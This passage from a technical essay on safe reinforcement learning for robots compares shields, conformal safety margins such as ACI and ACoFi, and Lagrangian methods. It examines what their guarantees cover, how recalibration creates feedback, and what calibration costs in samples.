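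The rule also suits graded costs better than violations that count as 0 or 1. Suppose the pillar robot may have three violations in 300 steps and m(t) is 1. The limit starts at 0.01, which blocks every violation. If the robot uses none of its budget, the limit climbs above 1 in the last few steps, and the shield then lets the robot enter the forbidden zone. Tomashevskiy's costs are graded, since they depend on how close the car comes to other vehicles.

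In four simulated driving tasks with varying traffic, adding the shield to a policy cut its average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. This comparison doesn't show whether the budget rule is better than a fixed threshold. The cars' minimum distance from others also fell in all four tasks, for example from 25.4 to 19.8 when merging. Tomashevskiy takes this to mean that the shield allows close driving when it is safe, but the decrease is surprising for a shield that limits proximity.

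*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) uses a budget to extend how far ahead the shield looks. It treats the remaining budget as part of the state and computes in advance whether that budget is enough to finish safely. The shield can then reject an action that uses little of the budget now but leads to states that will use much more.

### Adding a conformal margin

Many robots have only an unsound model that a neural network has learned from data. A shield based on such a model will sometimes approve unsafe actions. A conformal margin, like the one Zhou and colleagues add to the barrier condition, can allow for the model's errors.

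Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann (2023), in *Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments*, added a conformal safety filter to a robot that already had a trained policy and was moving among other agents. A neural network predicted each agent's position over the next seven time steps, or 0.7 seconds. Split conformal prediction on 1,000 recorded trajectories gave a radius around each predicted position, which was larger for steps further ahead. A second network learned to follow the original policy's planned path as closely as possible while staying out of these circles.

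In 1,000 simulated runs with four other agents, collisions fell from 49 to 10 and timeouts from 14 to 8. The average time to the goal rose from 7.5 to 8.3 seconds. A version that used Gaussian uncertainty instead of conformal radii took 10.05 seconds because its margins were wider than necessary.

Ten collisions in 1,000 runs matches the paper's 1% target, but the theory doesn't fully explain the result. The method divides the 1% over the 80 steps of a typical run, which leaves 1 in 8,000 per step. A finite radius at that level requires at least 7,999 calibration trajectories. With only 1,000 calibration trajectories, the formula gives an infinite radius, so the experiments must have used a less strict level. The filter is also trained to avoid the circles, but nothing blocks an action that enters one.

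The guarantee also assumes that the robot doesn't affect how the other agents move. Strawn and colleagues checked this indirectly by comparing prediction errors for agents that came close to one another and agents that didn't. They found little difference except at the largest distances, where they had less data. They suggest adaptive conformal prediction as a way to relax the assumption.

### ACoFi: an adaptive threshold on a learned safety value

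Huriot and colleagues' adaptive conformal filtering (ACoFi) adjusts its margin while the robot is running. It relies on a learned estimate of whether the robot can still avoid failure, rather than on predicted positions.

The robot's current distance from the nearest obstacle, l(t), is a poor measure of safety on its own, because a fast car can be far from a wall and still be unable to stop in time. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a theory from control engineering, uses a value V instead. Ignoring discounting, V is the smallest l(t) that the robot will reach from its current state if it acts as safely as possible. V is negative if failure is unavoidable. A related function, Q, gives the value of taking a particular action first and acting as safely as possible afterwards.

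Computing these values exactly becomes impractical with many variables, for much the same reason as synthesising a shield. Huriot and colleagues therefore train a neural network to estimate Q from camera images. The training target for each step is

R(t) = (1 − g) · l(t) + g · min(l(t), V(t+1)),

where g is a discount factor of 0.98. R(t) is therefore close to the smaller of the current distance and the value of the next state. The robot can compute it one step after acting and compare it with the Q that it had predicted. The nonconformity score is

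max(Q(t) − R(t), 0).

This is positive only if the network overestimated safety. A step that turns out safer than predicted gets a score of zero.

At each step, ACI sets a margin q(t) from all past scores. The task policy, which pursues the goal without regard for safety, proposes an action. The filter accepts it if

Q(t) ≥ q(t) + gε + (1 − g) · l(t),

where ε is a small positive buffer. Otherwise the filter hands control to the learned safe policy, which takes the action with the highest Q.

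If ε is 0.1, the distance is 2 and the margin is 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 + 0.098 + 0.04, or about 0.64. A filter with a fixed threshold of 0.1 would accept an action with a Q of 0.6, but ACoFi rejects it. If recent predictions have been good and the margin has shrunk to 0.3, the threshold is about 0.44 and ACoFi accepts the same action.

### What the theorem covers

If a step is not a miss, R(t) is at least Q(t) − q(t). From the definition of R(t), it is also at most (1 − g) · l(t) + g · V(t+1). Putting these together gives

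V(t+1) ≥ (Q(t) − q(t) − (1 − g) · l(t))/g.

Under the theorem, this lower bound holds on at least a fraction 1 − α of steps in the long run, which follows from the ACI guarantee. The right side is at least ε for any action that passed the filter, so the task policy can bring the value below ε on at most a fraction α of all steps.

The paper also states this limit as a share of the steps on which the task policy was in control, but that doesn't follow. If the task policy acts on 58% of steps and α is 0.2, all the misses could fall on those steps, where the miss rate could then be as high as 35%.

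The definition of a miss is a deeper limitation, because R(t) depends on V(t+1), which comes from the same network as Q(t). If the network overestimates the safety of two successive states by about the same amount, the errors cancel and the score stays near zero. The mistake shows up only when the network changes its estimate or the distance becomes small. The theorem therefore limits how often the network's safety estimate one step later is lower than predicted, not how often the robot crashes.

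The theorem also doesn't certify the fallback policy. That policy picks the action the network rates highest, so it tends to pick actions that the network overrates. While the margin is infinite, even a crash doesn't count as a miss. Alshiekh and colleagues' shield avoids this problem if its abstraction is right, because it only lets the agent enter states from which it can continue safely.

### ACoFi against a fixed threshold

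Huriot and colleagues first tested ACoFi on a simulated Dubins car, which moves forward and can only steer. The car had to reach a goal five times without hitting either of two obstacles. The network had learned from a car with constant speed and exact steering. In three of the four test conditions, random disturbances changed the speed, the steering or both by up to 100%. The target rate α was 0.2, and the figures below are per-run averages over 16 runs of about 600 steps each. "Low-value steps" are steps where V was at or below 0.1.

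| Condition | Low-value steps: fixed threshold | Low-value steps: ACoFi | Steps under safe policy: fixed threshold | Steps under safe policy: ACoFi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 22.3 |
| Random speed | 3.8 | 2.0 | 13.9 | 22.2 |
| Random steering | 4.8 | 1.7 | 18.4 | 25.7 |
| Both | 3.4 | 2.4 | 18.2 | 25.7 |

Without a filter, the car had between 15 and 20 low-value steps per run. ACoFi had the fewest in every condition and still reached every goal, with little or no delay. But it also used the safe policy more often, so a fixed threshold set somewhat higher might have done as well. An α of 0.2 would allow about 120 misses in 600 steps, far more than the number of low-value steps, so this test provides little evidence of how tight the guarantee is.

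The second test, CarGoal from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, was much harder. A car had to use images to steer past fixed hazards and movable cubes to a goal, and a new goal appeared each time it reached one. The figures are averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps.

| Policy | Steps with negative V | Steps under safe policy | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 287.2 | – | 5.92 |
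| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.5 | 54.1 | 438.3 | 0.96 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.2 | 36.0 | 424.4 | 1.20 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.1 | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

The results at α = 0.2 are better evidence for the adaptive threshold. ACoFi had about a quarter as many negative-value steps as the fixed threshold, although it used the safe policy slightly less and reached about as many goals. The improvement must therefore come from switching at better moments.

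However, the task policy reached nearly six goals on its own and only about one with either filter. The safe policy, which nobody has certified, was in control more than 40% of the time.

Both tests also used the learned V to measure safety. Huriot and colleagues point out that a negative V doesn't always mean failure is inevitable, since V is only an approximation. For the same reason, a positive V doesn't prove the car was safe. The simulator had the true distance to each obstacle, so counting collisions would have been a more direct measure.

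### Warning instead of blocking

When no trustworthy fallback exists, a system can at least warn a person. *Conformal Preemption of Failures in Sequential Decision-Making Agents* (Katz, Braimah and colleagues, 2026) adds a conformal alarm to a trained policy. The user chooses how much notice to get and what rate of failures without a warning is acceptable. The method keeps the rate below that limit if the calibration and test episodes are exchangeable. In experiments that broke this assumption, the rate rose relatively slowly.

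An alarm that sounds in every episode would meet this guarantee, so false alarms matter too. Katz and colleagues trained the alarm to keep false alarms rare. In problems small enough to calculate the best possible false-alarm rate, their alarm came close to it. They also tested the method on simulated humanoid walking and on a quadcopter that had to avoid obstacles.

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) instead guarantees a limit on false alarms. It calibrates an alarm on successful runs so that at most a fraction α of new successful runs triggers it. An alarm that never sounds would meet this guarantee. For a robot near people, a limit on missed failures is more useful, but calibrating it requires examples of failure, which are expensive to collect on real hardware.

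### When the robot misreads its own state

A shield can have a perfect model of the dynamics and still allow a dangerous action if the robot's estimate of its position is wrong. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues studied this problem with a simulated aircraft that must follow the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network uses a camera image to classify the aircraft's position and heading into one of 15 states.

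Conformal prediction replaces the network's single estimate of the state with a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield then allows an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the set. This requires no model of how the camera images are produced, which would be very hard to write.

A higher coverage level makes the sets larger, which leaves fewer actions that are safe for every member of a set. At 95% coverage, the aircraft was less likely to fail and completed its run more often than with a shield that used the network's single output. At 99% and 99.5%, it failed even less but often got stuck with no allowed action.

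In later work, Scarbro and Mangal, two of the same researchers, instead use labelled images to estimate how often the network gives each answer in each true state, with a confidence interval around every estimate. They use Clopper–Pearson intervals, a standard method for proportions, so this part is not conformal. The shield combines these intervals with the whole history of observations to compute a range of probabilities for each state. It allows an action only if, throughout that range, the action is safe with probability at least b.

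If the true error rates lie within the intervals and the dynamics model is exact, the chance of staying safe for H steps in the test problems is at least bᴴ. With b = 0.95 and 20 steps, this lower bound is only 36%. In one set of simulated runs with those settings, the aircraft avoided failure 66% of the time.

The comparison of the two shields used 200 simulated runs per setting on the taxiing task. When each shield was tuned for the fewest failures, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs, got stuck in 85.5% and finished safely in 2%. The interval shield failed in 32%, got stuck in 46% and finished safely in 22%. When tuned for the most safe finishes instead, the conformal shield finished safely in 25% of runs. A simpler shield that tracks a single best estimate of the probabilities finished safely in 38%.

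None of these would be acceptable on a real taxiway, but they show the limitations of the conformal shield, which uses one image at a time and treats every state in its set as equally important, however unlikely. Using the history provides more information but is much slower. The interval shield was practical for problems with 16 and 50 states but not for those with 82 and 344.

The two shields also depend on their data in different ways. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues calibrated on images from randomly chosen positions, but a shielded aircraft visits some positions far more often than others. The calibration images are therefore not exchangeable with the new ones, so they leave a proof of their safety guarantee to future work. They propose collecting new calibration data with the shield on, recalibrating and repeating, though each recalibration changes the shield and so the positions the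 aircraft visits. The interval shield avoids this problem because it estimates the network's error rates separately for each state, and those rates don't depend on how often the aircraft visits the state. It would still fail if the error rates moved outside their intervals, for example because the light changed.

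## Does the guarantee hold when the learner changes its own data?

Recalibrating the taxiing aircraft's shield changes where the aircraft goes, which changes the data for the next calibration. A robot with a conformal margin has the same feedback loop after every policy update. The margin determines which actions pass the check, and those actions determine which states the robot visits. The size of the model's errors depends on those states, and the errors set the next margin. Errors recorded under an earlier policy are therefore not exchangeable with errors under the current one, so the proof of split conformal prediction no longer applies.

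In feedback covariate shift, a term from *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022), earlier data influence which cases come next, but the relationship between a case and its outcome stays the same. That fits the pillar robot, since the floor doesn't change when the robot takes a new route. The problem is harder for a car among pedestrians, because people react to how it drives. An error bar from recordings of people crossing in front of a slow car may be wrong for a fast car, even at the same spot.

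Some recent methods still assume that errors during operation are exchangeable with calibration errors. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) describes a controller that plans with a learned model of camera images and keeps its plans inside the region that the calibration data cover. This reduces the mismatch between operation and calibration, but the guarantee still requires exchangeability.

### A margin that causes violations

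*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which calibrating under a safe policy makes the next policy unsafe. The system has a single state x, which starts between 0 and 1 and must not fall below 0. The model predicts that x changes at a rate equal to the command u, but the true rate is −(1 + x)u, so the model has the direction wrong.

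During calibration the command is always −0.3, which makes x rise, so every run is safe. In 90% of runs, the largest model error is at most about 1.34, and this value becomes the margin. With this margin, the barrier condition requires a predicted rate of at least 1.34 − 0.5x, so the controller now issues commands of 0.84 or more. The model predicts that x will rise quickly, but it falls, and every run ends in a violation. The largest error in each run is about twice the margin.

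Without any margin, the same controller would never have issued a positive command and x would have stayed at or above zero, so the margin caused the violations. The example is extreme, because few models are wrong about the direction of every command. But Kushwaha and Biron's results with a fixed margin suggest that a stale margin can also fail badly in less contrived settings.

### Choosing the action that looks safest

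A second problem is that a planner comparing many actions tends to overestimate the value of the one it picks, even if the model's errors average zero. The online entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes an example from a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. Three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who picks that option should expect it to turn out 0.85 worse than estimated.

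The same thing can happen in a safety check. Suppose every available action falls just short of the barrier condition, and the margin covers 95% of the model's overestimates. Each action then has about a 5% chance of passing wrongly. If the planner tries ten actions with independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 100 actions, it is over 99%. Similar actions tend to have similar errors, so a real planner would make this mistake less often, but still more than 5% of the time.

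The margin can allow for the bias if the calibration scores come from actions that the same planner selected in the same way. It fails if the scores come from random actions, or if the planner now compares more candidates than before. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that coverage on selected cases can be far below the nominal rate, and recommend calibrating only on cases that would have passed the same selection. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) requires separate coverage for each action that the agent might choose. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Conformal Policy Control* that the bias also affects the choice between whole policies.

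A robot also sees the outcome of only the action it takes. *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (Qiao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that ACI then keeps its average coverage over the actions taken on target, but can cover individual actions poorly. In one simulation, where some actions could have as little as a 0.1% chance of selection, a nominal 90% set for the worst-covered action contained only about 42% of the outcomes that action would have had if the agent had chosen it every time. If the policy later shifts toward that action, it starts with a margin that is much too narrow.

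Their remedy weights each miss by one over the probability of choosing the action, so a miss on an action with a 1% chance counts 100 times. This requires every action to keep some minimum probability in every situation, which is acceptable for a website choosing what to recommend but not for a robot that might drive into the pillar. The requirement also rules out Thompson sampling without forced exploration, which is how Zhou and colleagues' robot explores.

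Lagrangian methods have the same weakness. When the cost is above its limit, the learning algorithm favors actions with a low estimated cost, which tend to be those whose cost the critic underestimates. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) found that the critics' estimates during training were consistently below the average cost over 1,000 episodes, with both CPO and the PID Lagrangian method. Their correction adds an extra cost to states that resemble earlier unsafe ones. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports severe underestimation with a Lagrangian version of SAC, and replaces the estimate with an upper confidence bound from several critics. A shield computed from a correct model avoids this problem because it has no estimation errors that could affect which actions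 the algorithm favors.

### Settling for a long-run average

ACI's bound holds for every possible sequence of outcomes, including one that the robot's own decisions produce, so neither the circular dependence nor the selection bias can invalidate it. But the bound is weak because it limits only the long-run rate of misses. *Online selective conformal inference* (2025) points out that the chance of a miss at a given moment can be far from α even when the data are independent draws from one distribution. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) adds that a rule can achieve the right long-run coverage without using any information about the data.

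For example, a rule could set an infinite margin for 19 of every 20 steps and, on the 20th, a margin so low that every outcome counts as a miss. Its coverage would be exactly 95%, but a robot using it would follow its fallback policy for 19 steps and then accept any action on the 20th. ACI is far more sensible, but this rule also meets its long-run guarantee.

In versions of ACI with a shrinking step size, the chance of a miss at each step also approaches α if the data are independent draws from one distribution. But a learner's data don't come from one distribution while its policy is still changing, and a small step size makes the margin slow to adjust to the change.

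### Freezing the policy

A designer who wants a guarantee for the next run can stop the learning, collect fresh runs and calibrate on those. Si and colleagues did this with their question-answering agent, and it worked because the questions didn't depend on the threshold. With a robot, a new margin changes which actions are allowed, so adopting it creates a new policy, and the fresh runs came from the old one. The designer can still use the fresh runs to test the current margin. If the quantile of their scores is no larger than that margin, the guarantee holds as long as the policy stays frozen.

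Recalibrating takes a lot of data. In *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, Cherenson and Panagou (2026) use a rule that lets the designer choose how confident to be in the particular calibration set collected. To be 95% confident that at least 95% of runs will stay within the margin, the designer needs at least 59 runs, and with exactly 59 the margin has to be the largest score. At 300 steps per run, that is 17,700 steps. Zhou and colleagues' mobile robot completed all its training in 50 episodes, so recalibrating this way even once would take more runs than the training did.

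Repeated recalibration may eventually reach a fixed point, where the policy with margin r produces errors whose quantile is r. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) studies coverage at such points. The number of samples needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − L)², where L measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the predictor. Compared with no response, this is four times as many samples at L = 0.5 and 100 times as many at L = 0.9. The guarantee applies at the fixed point and, with a small penalty, close to it, but not earlier in the recalibration process.

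### Widening the margin before each update

In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) let the policy keep changing, and they widen the margin in advance to allow for each change. Their main example is a simulated car that must stay at least 0.8 metres from a pedestrian, who moves away as the car approaches. A fixed model predicts the pedestrian's path. The nonconformity score of a run is the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions at any step.

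The car first drives its current plan π many times, and the conformal quantile of the scores is q. Before it switches to a new plan π′, it sets the margin to at least

q + β‖π′ − π‖.

Here ‖π′ − π‖ is the largest difference between the two plans' controls at any time step. The constant β limits how far the pedestrian's path can shift per unit of that difference (this β is not the rate in the barrier condition).

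This works because, if both plans ran with the same random influences on the pedestrian, the pedestrian's position would differ by at most β‖π′ − π‖ at any step, and so the two scores would differ by no more than that. Whenever the old score is at most q, the new one is at most q + β‖π′ − π‖. The technique, adversarially robust conformal prediction, comes from a 2022 paper by Asaf Gendler and coauthors. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues treat the policy update as the adversary's change to the data.

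The margin depends on the new plan, but the planner needs the margin to find that plan. One solution is to search for the smallest margin that satisfies the inequality. A faster one assumes that the plan changes smoothly with the margin. The condition then becomes

r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|,

where r is the old margin, r′ is the new one, and κ combines β with the plan's sensitivity to the margin. If r is 2 metres, q is 0.8 metres and κ is 0.5, the smallest valid margin is 1.2 metres, which is 0.8 plus half of the 0.8-metre change. So the car can't go straight down to the 0.8 metres that the data suggest. If q comes out at 2.2 metres instead, the margin has to rise to 2.4.

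The guarantee for each new plan assumes that the car's first margin is already safe, the calibration runs are independent, and β is valid. At least one plan must also satisfy the safety constraint for every pedestrian path within the margin. In this example, the plan must stay at least 0.8 metres plus r′ from the predicted position at every step. If no plan can, the theorem does not provide a new one.

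A valid β is the hardest of these to supply. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive a formula for it from how strongly the car and the pedestrian respond at each step. For their own simulation, using the pedestrian's responses at distances of 0.8 metres or more, the formula gives a β of about 190. This means that if two plans differ by 1 metre per second, the pedestrian's path is allowed to shift by about 190 metres. The simulated pedestrian walks at no more than about 1.5 metres per second, so it can cover only about 7.5 metres in the 5-second run. A usable margin therefore requires a much smaller β estimated from data, which Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues allow, but the estimate can be wrong.

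### Experiments with the wider margin

The 2026 paper applies the same idea to barrier functions. In one test, a simulated robot crossed a maze of 17 round obstacles, and its model was least accurate near them. The target coverage was 90% in both this test and the pedestrian test. The table shows the share of runs in which the error stayed within the margin.

| How the controller set its margin | Car and pedestrian | Maze |
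|---|---|---|
| Calibrated once | near zero | 66.8% |
| Recalibrated after each episode, no allowance for the update | near zero at first, then recovered | 87.2% |
| Recalibrated with the allowance | at target or above | 99.8% |

The early failure of plain recalibration with the pedestrian is an example of this circularity. The car started with a very wide margin and kept its distance, so it hardly disturbed the pedestrian and the prediction errors were small. A margin based on those errors let the car drive much closer. The pedestrian then moved out of the way, which the model had not predicted, and the errors exceeded the margin. With the allowance, the margin shrank gradually and settled near 0.78 metres. Without recalibration, the margins stayed at about 0.54 metres, which gave the car a more direct route but no valid guarantee.

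In a third test, one quadcopter flew among five others. The margin fell from 8 metres to 3.82 after one update and to about 1 metre after five, and the reward rose from about 1.6 to 2.68. There were no collisions under any rule, even those without the allowance. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other quadcopters, which had learned to avoid collisions and reacted little to the first one's policy. The margin settled even though the test used κ = 0.6 and their proof of convergence requires κ below 1/3, so the condition is stricter than necessary in at least some cases.

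This approach also needs a lot of data. The car drove 1,000 runs between updates and the quadcopter flew 200. Each calibration also had a 5% chance of failure in these tests. To be 95% confident that 20 updates are all valid, a designer can divide the 5% among them. At 95% coverage, this raises the minimum from 59 runs per update to 117.

In all three tests, only the margin changed between episodes. A reinforcement-learning agent also changes its policy to earn more reward, and each of those changes adds to ‖π′ − π‖. PPO and CPO limit the average change over the states the agent visits, but the allowance depends on the largest change in any state. Nobody has yet shown that the allowance stays small enough to be useful while a neural-network policy is learning quickly.

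Cherenson and Panagou extend the approach to teams of robots, where each robot's errors depend on what the others do. They combine the scores of all robots of one type into a single score per mission, so only the missions have to be independent. The designer can also allow a fixed number of robots to exceed the margin, such as one in a team of five.

### An average over states

Even if coverage holds after every policy update, it is an average, so the pillar robot's misses can all occur near the pillar. *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (2022) notes that a robot with a bad prediction does not benefit from the precise predictions other robots receive.

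Statisticians call coverage in each individual state conditional coverage. No useful method can guarantee it for all distributions, because the intervals would need infinite expected length whenever the inputs are continuous. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) credits this result to Vovk in 2012 and to Lei and Wasserman in 2014. It holds because a robot with a continuous state almost never returns to exactly the same one. However many calibration cases it has, the model could be badly wrong on a patch of floor so small that no case falls there. An interval that has to be right on every such patch must allow for any outcome. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) cites similar results for intervals around the conditional mean or median.

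The theorem still allows a designer to calibrate by region or to assume that the error distribution varies smoothly from state to state. Under the smoothness assumption, conditional coverage improves with more data. Both approaches need more data from the places where the robot should spend the least time.

A Lagrangian method gives a weaker guarantee because it limits only an average over states and runs. A shield can give a guarantee in every state because it starts from a model of what the environment can do. The impossibility result does not rule this out, since it applies only to methods that assume nothing about the distribution. Barrier functions can do the same if they are given a true bound on the model's error. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues (2026) prove that every run that starts safe stays safe if the error is below the margin for every state and action. Conformal prediction replaces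 that bound with a quantile estimated from data, so its guarantee covers most runs rather than all of them.

### Accidents that end the run

A long-run miss rate is meaningful only if the system keeps running. Suppose a robot goes 99 steps without a miss and then wrecks itself on the hundredth. Its miss rate is 1%, well within a 5% target, but it has no later steps where a wider margin could help. Even the cost-aware rule of Wu and colleagues reacts only after the damage.

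A guarantee for each run is more suitable, but certifying that accidents are rare without making assumptions takes many runs. By Cherenson and Panagou's rule, a designer needs at least 2,995 runs with a fixed policy to be 95% confident that at most one run in 1,000 will exceed the margin. Few people could collect that many on a real robot after every policy update.

With a Lagrangian method, the designer can assign a high cost to crashes. If each crash has a cost of 100 and the limit on expected cost is 1, a policy that meets the limit crashes in at most 1% of runs. However, the critic learns where crashes happen mainly from crashes, so the method is a good option in a simulator but a poor one for a lab's only robot. A shield can prevent an accident that has never happened, as long as its model includes the transitions that lead to it. In Alshiekh and colleagues' water tank example, the shield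 can close the valve in time even if the tank has never overflowed.

### Misses without violations, and the reverse

All three controllers kept the robot safe in every maze run, even though the one that calibrated only once exceeded its margin in a third of its runs. The allowance raised coverage from 87.2% to 99.8% but made no difference to safety, because the barrier condition already kept the robot far enough from the obstacles to absorb the errors. So a shortfall in coverage doesn't show that a robot is dangerous. In the example with the misleading model, however, coverage fell to zero and every run was unsafe.

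Violations can also occur without misses. A robot that is sliding toward the pillar with no way to stop may predict the collision perfectly.

Lagrangian methods have their clearest advantage here, because the designer doesn't have to work out what a given miss rate means for safety. The critic's underestimates of cost weaken the link between the constraint and safety during training, but they can still be checked against the recorded cost. A shield's guarantee also applies directly to violations. A conformal method can do something similar by calibrating on recorded violations instead of prediction errors, as Prinster and colleagues do.

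### From one step to all of training

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues score whole runs because a small risk at each step would add up over a run. But β grows quickly with the length of the run, because each change in the car's behaviour affects the pedestrian, whose new position affects everything that follows. In the pedestrian simulation, doubling the run from 5 to 10 seconds would raise the formula's β from about 190 to about 15,000.

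A run is also only a small part of training. If each of 50 training runs has a 90% chance of staying safe, independently of the others, the chance that all 50 stay safe is about 0.5%, and on average five will be unsafe. For a 95% chance that all 50 stay safe, each run would need about a 99.9% chance, which again requires calibration sets of thousands of runs.

A Lagrangian limit applies to a whole run, so the designer doesn't have to combine the risks of separate steps, but it holds only on average and usually only after training. A strict shield's guarantee lasts the longest of the three. Its proof covers every action the shield allows, so it holds throughout training, however the policy changes.

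## Do adaptive thresholds save samples and computation?

Supporters of adaptive margins also say that they reduce the samples and computation needed for learning. This is plausible because the margin determines which actions the robot tries, and therefore which data it learns from. But Zhou and colleagues' regret bound doesn't contain the threshold, so it doesn't show such a saving. Any estimate of the saving should also count the trials needed to collect the data that set the margin.

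### How a margin changes what the robot learns

A margin that is too wide keeps the robot away from places where it would learn something useful. If the fastest route passes 60 centimetres from the pillar and the margin keeps the robot at least 80 centimetres away, the robot never learns that the route is safe. Its model also gets no data from that strip of floor, so its predictions there stay poor.

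A margin that is too narrow wastes trials on failures. A crash ends the run early, and somebody may have to set the robot up again. If a run lasts 30 seconds and a reset takes two minutes, each reset takes as long as four more runs. After the first crash at a corner shows where the danger begins, further crashes there add very little information. Carr and colleagues' shielded agents learned faster mainly because they lost fewer episodes to such failures.

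An adaptive margin should start wide and shrink as the model improves. Suppose the model's errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 4 centimetres in the first ten episodes and 2 centimetres in the next ten. A margin of 3.9 centimetres would cover 95% of the newer errors, but the 95% quantile of all the errors on the list is 6.6 centimetres, because half of them come from the older, worse model. With that margin the robot almost never has a miss, so ACI raises its working level, and the margin shrinks to 3.9 centimetres when the level reaches about 0.19. Dropping old errors from the list would also fix this problem, without ACI.

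The margin can also get stuck too wide. Suppose the designer calibrates separately for the region near the pillar, and the robot's first few predictions there are badly wrong. The margin for that region may become so wide that no action leading into it passes the check. The robot then collects no new error measurements there, so neither the list nor the working level changes, even if the model has since improved.

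A single margin for the whole room doesn't get stuck like this, because hits on open floor keep raising the working level until the margin shrinks. But it also shrinks near the pillar, whether or not the model has improved there. The designer has to choose between this and separate margins for different areas, which may never shrink near the pillar.

### The calibration bill

A finite split conformal margin requires at least (1 − α)/α calibration cases, where α is the allowed miss rate, so lowering α from 5% to 0.1% raises the minimum from 19 cases to 999. If the designer allows 10% of runs to contain a miss and divides that evenly over 50 steps, each step is allowed 0.2%, which requires 499 cases. When each step has its own margin, a run supplies only one case per margin, so the robot has to drive 499 runs, or 24,950 steps. Scoring each run by its largest error requires only nine runs, or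 450 steps, for the same 10%.

These minimums understate the total data needed, because calibration cases can't also be used to fit the model. In one experiment by Prinster and colleagues, each newly labelled record was equally likely to go to the training set or the calibration set, so about half the new labels weren't used for training.

ACI largely avoids both problems. The robot predicts, acts, records the error and only then adds the step to its training data, so it can use each step for both calibration and training. At α = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, a robot with no earlier scores has a finite margin after 17 steps, since each step with an infinite margin counts as a hit and raises the working level slightly. Until then it has to follow its fallback policy, which does little harm if the fallback is safe. However, the robot loses the guarantee for each new case.

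### Looking for the edge of safety

A designer can also save samples by choosing test conditions more carefully. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) does this for a trained policy that a factory is deciding whether to use. Its test problems are a simulated paper mill and the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant. The method keeps the conformal threshold fixed and adapts the choice of test conditions, such as the amount of sensor noise or delay.

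Each simulated run gets a safety score, and a score below 0.8 counts as a failure. A Gaussian process predicts the score under untested conditions. The next run uses conditions that the factory is likely to encounter and for which the predicted score is uncertain and close to 0.8. Runs that will obviously succeed or fail wouldn't change the decision, so the method does few of them. A trained network then estimates the policy's risk from the results, and a conformal correction raises the estimate to allow for error. The factory deploys the policy if the corrected risk is at most 5% and rejects it if the uncorrected estimate is above 5%. Otherwise, it keeps using a conventional controller.

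The search took 152 runs per policy, compared with 280 and 320 for two methods that don't aim for the boundary. The paper describes this as roughly doubling sample efficiency. An older method that also samples near the boundary, but ignores how likely the conditions are, needed 185. Most of the saving therefore comes from testing near the boundary, and the new weighting cuts the number of runs by a further 18%. The method also deployed fewer unsafe policies, 4.4% of its deployments compared with 8.6% for the best competing method.

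The 152 runs don't include those needed to build the certifier, which took 200 policies for training and 500 for calibration. If each of these 700 policies needed a search of the same length, that adds about 106,000 runs. Each calibration policy also needs fresh runs to establish whether it is really safe. At 500 runs per policy, the number at which Jang and colleagues consider the noise small, that is another 250,000. Unlike a lab with one robot, a factory that certifies many similar policies can spread these runs across them.

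Calibration may also need to be repeated. When operating conditions differed from the assumed ones by 30%, the share of unsafe deployments rose to 19.4%. Repeated recalibration reduced it to 9.2%, still twice the original rate.

### Limiting how far a new policy can move

Prinster and colleagues provide the best direct evidence that a calibrated limit can save trials. Their method, conformal policy control, starts with a safe policy whose violation rate is already within the target, and records of its outcomes. A learning algorithm then produces a new policy with a higher expected reward but unknown risk. The method sets how much of the new policy the agent may use.

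It does so by comparing the probabilities that the two policies give to each action, and capping the ratio of new to safe at a number β (not the rate in the barrier condition). If π₀(a) is the safe policy's probability of action a and π(a) is the new policy's, the constrained policy chooses a with probability proportional to

min(π(a), β · π₀(a)).

Suppose a robot can pass the pillar by a wide, middle or tight route. With β = 2, the probabilities might be as follows.

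| Route | Safe policy | New policy | Constrained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| Middle | 25% | 30% | 60% |
| Tight | 5% | 60% | 20% |

At β = 0.1 the result would be the safe policy again, and at β = 12 it would be the new one. The value of β comes from the old records:

1. Start with a very small β, where the constrained policy is almost identical to the safe one.
2. Weight each record by how much more likely the constrained policy is to take that action than the policy that produced the record. In the example, a record of the tight route counts four times, because its probability has risen from 5% to 20%.
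3. Add one imaginary record with the worst possible loss and the largest possible weight, to stand for the next action.
4. If the weighted average loss is at most α, increase β and repeat. Otherwise stop and use the last β that passed.

The search has to start with the most conservative policies, because picking the least conservative policy that looks acceptable would bring back the selection bias that affects planners.

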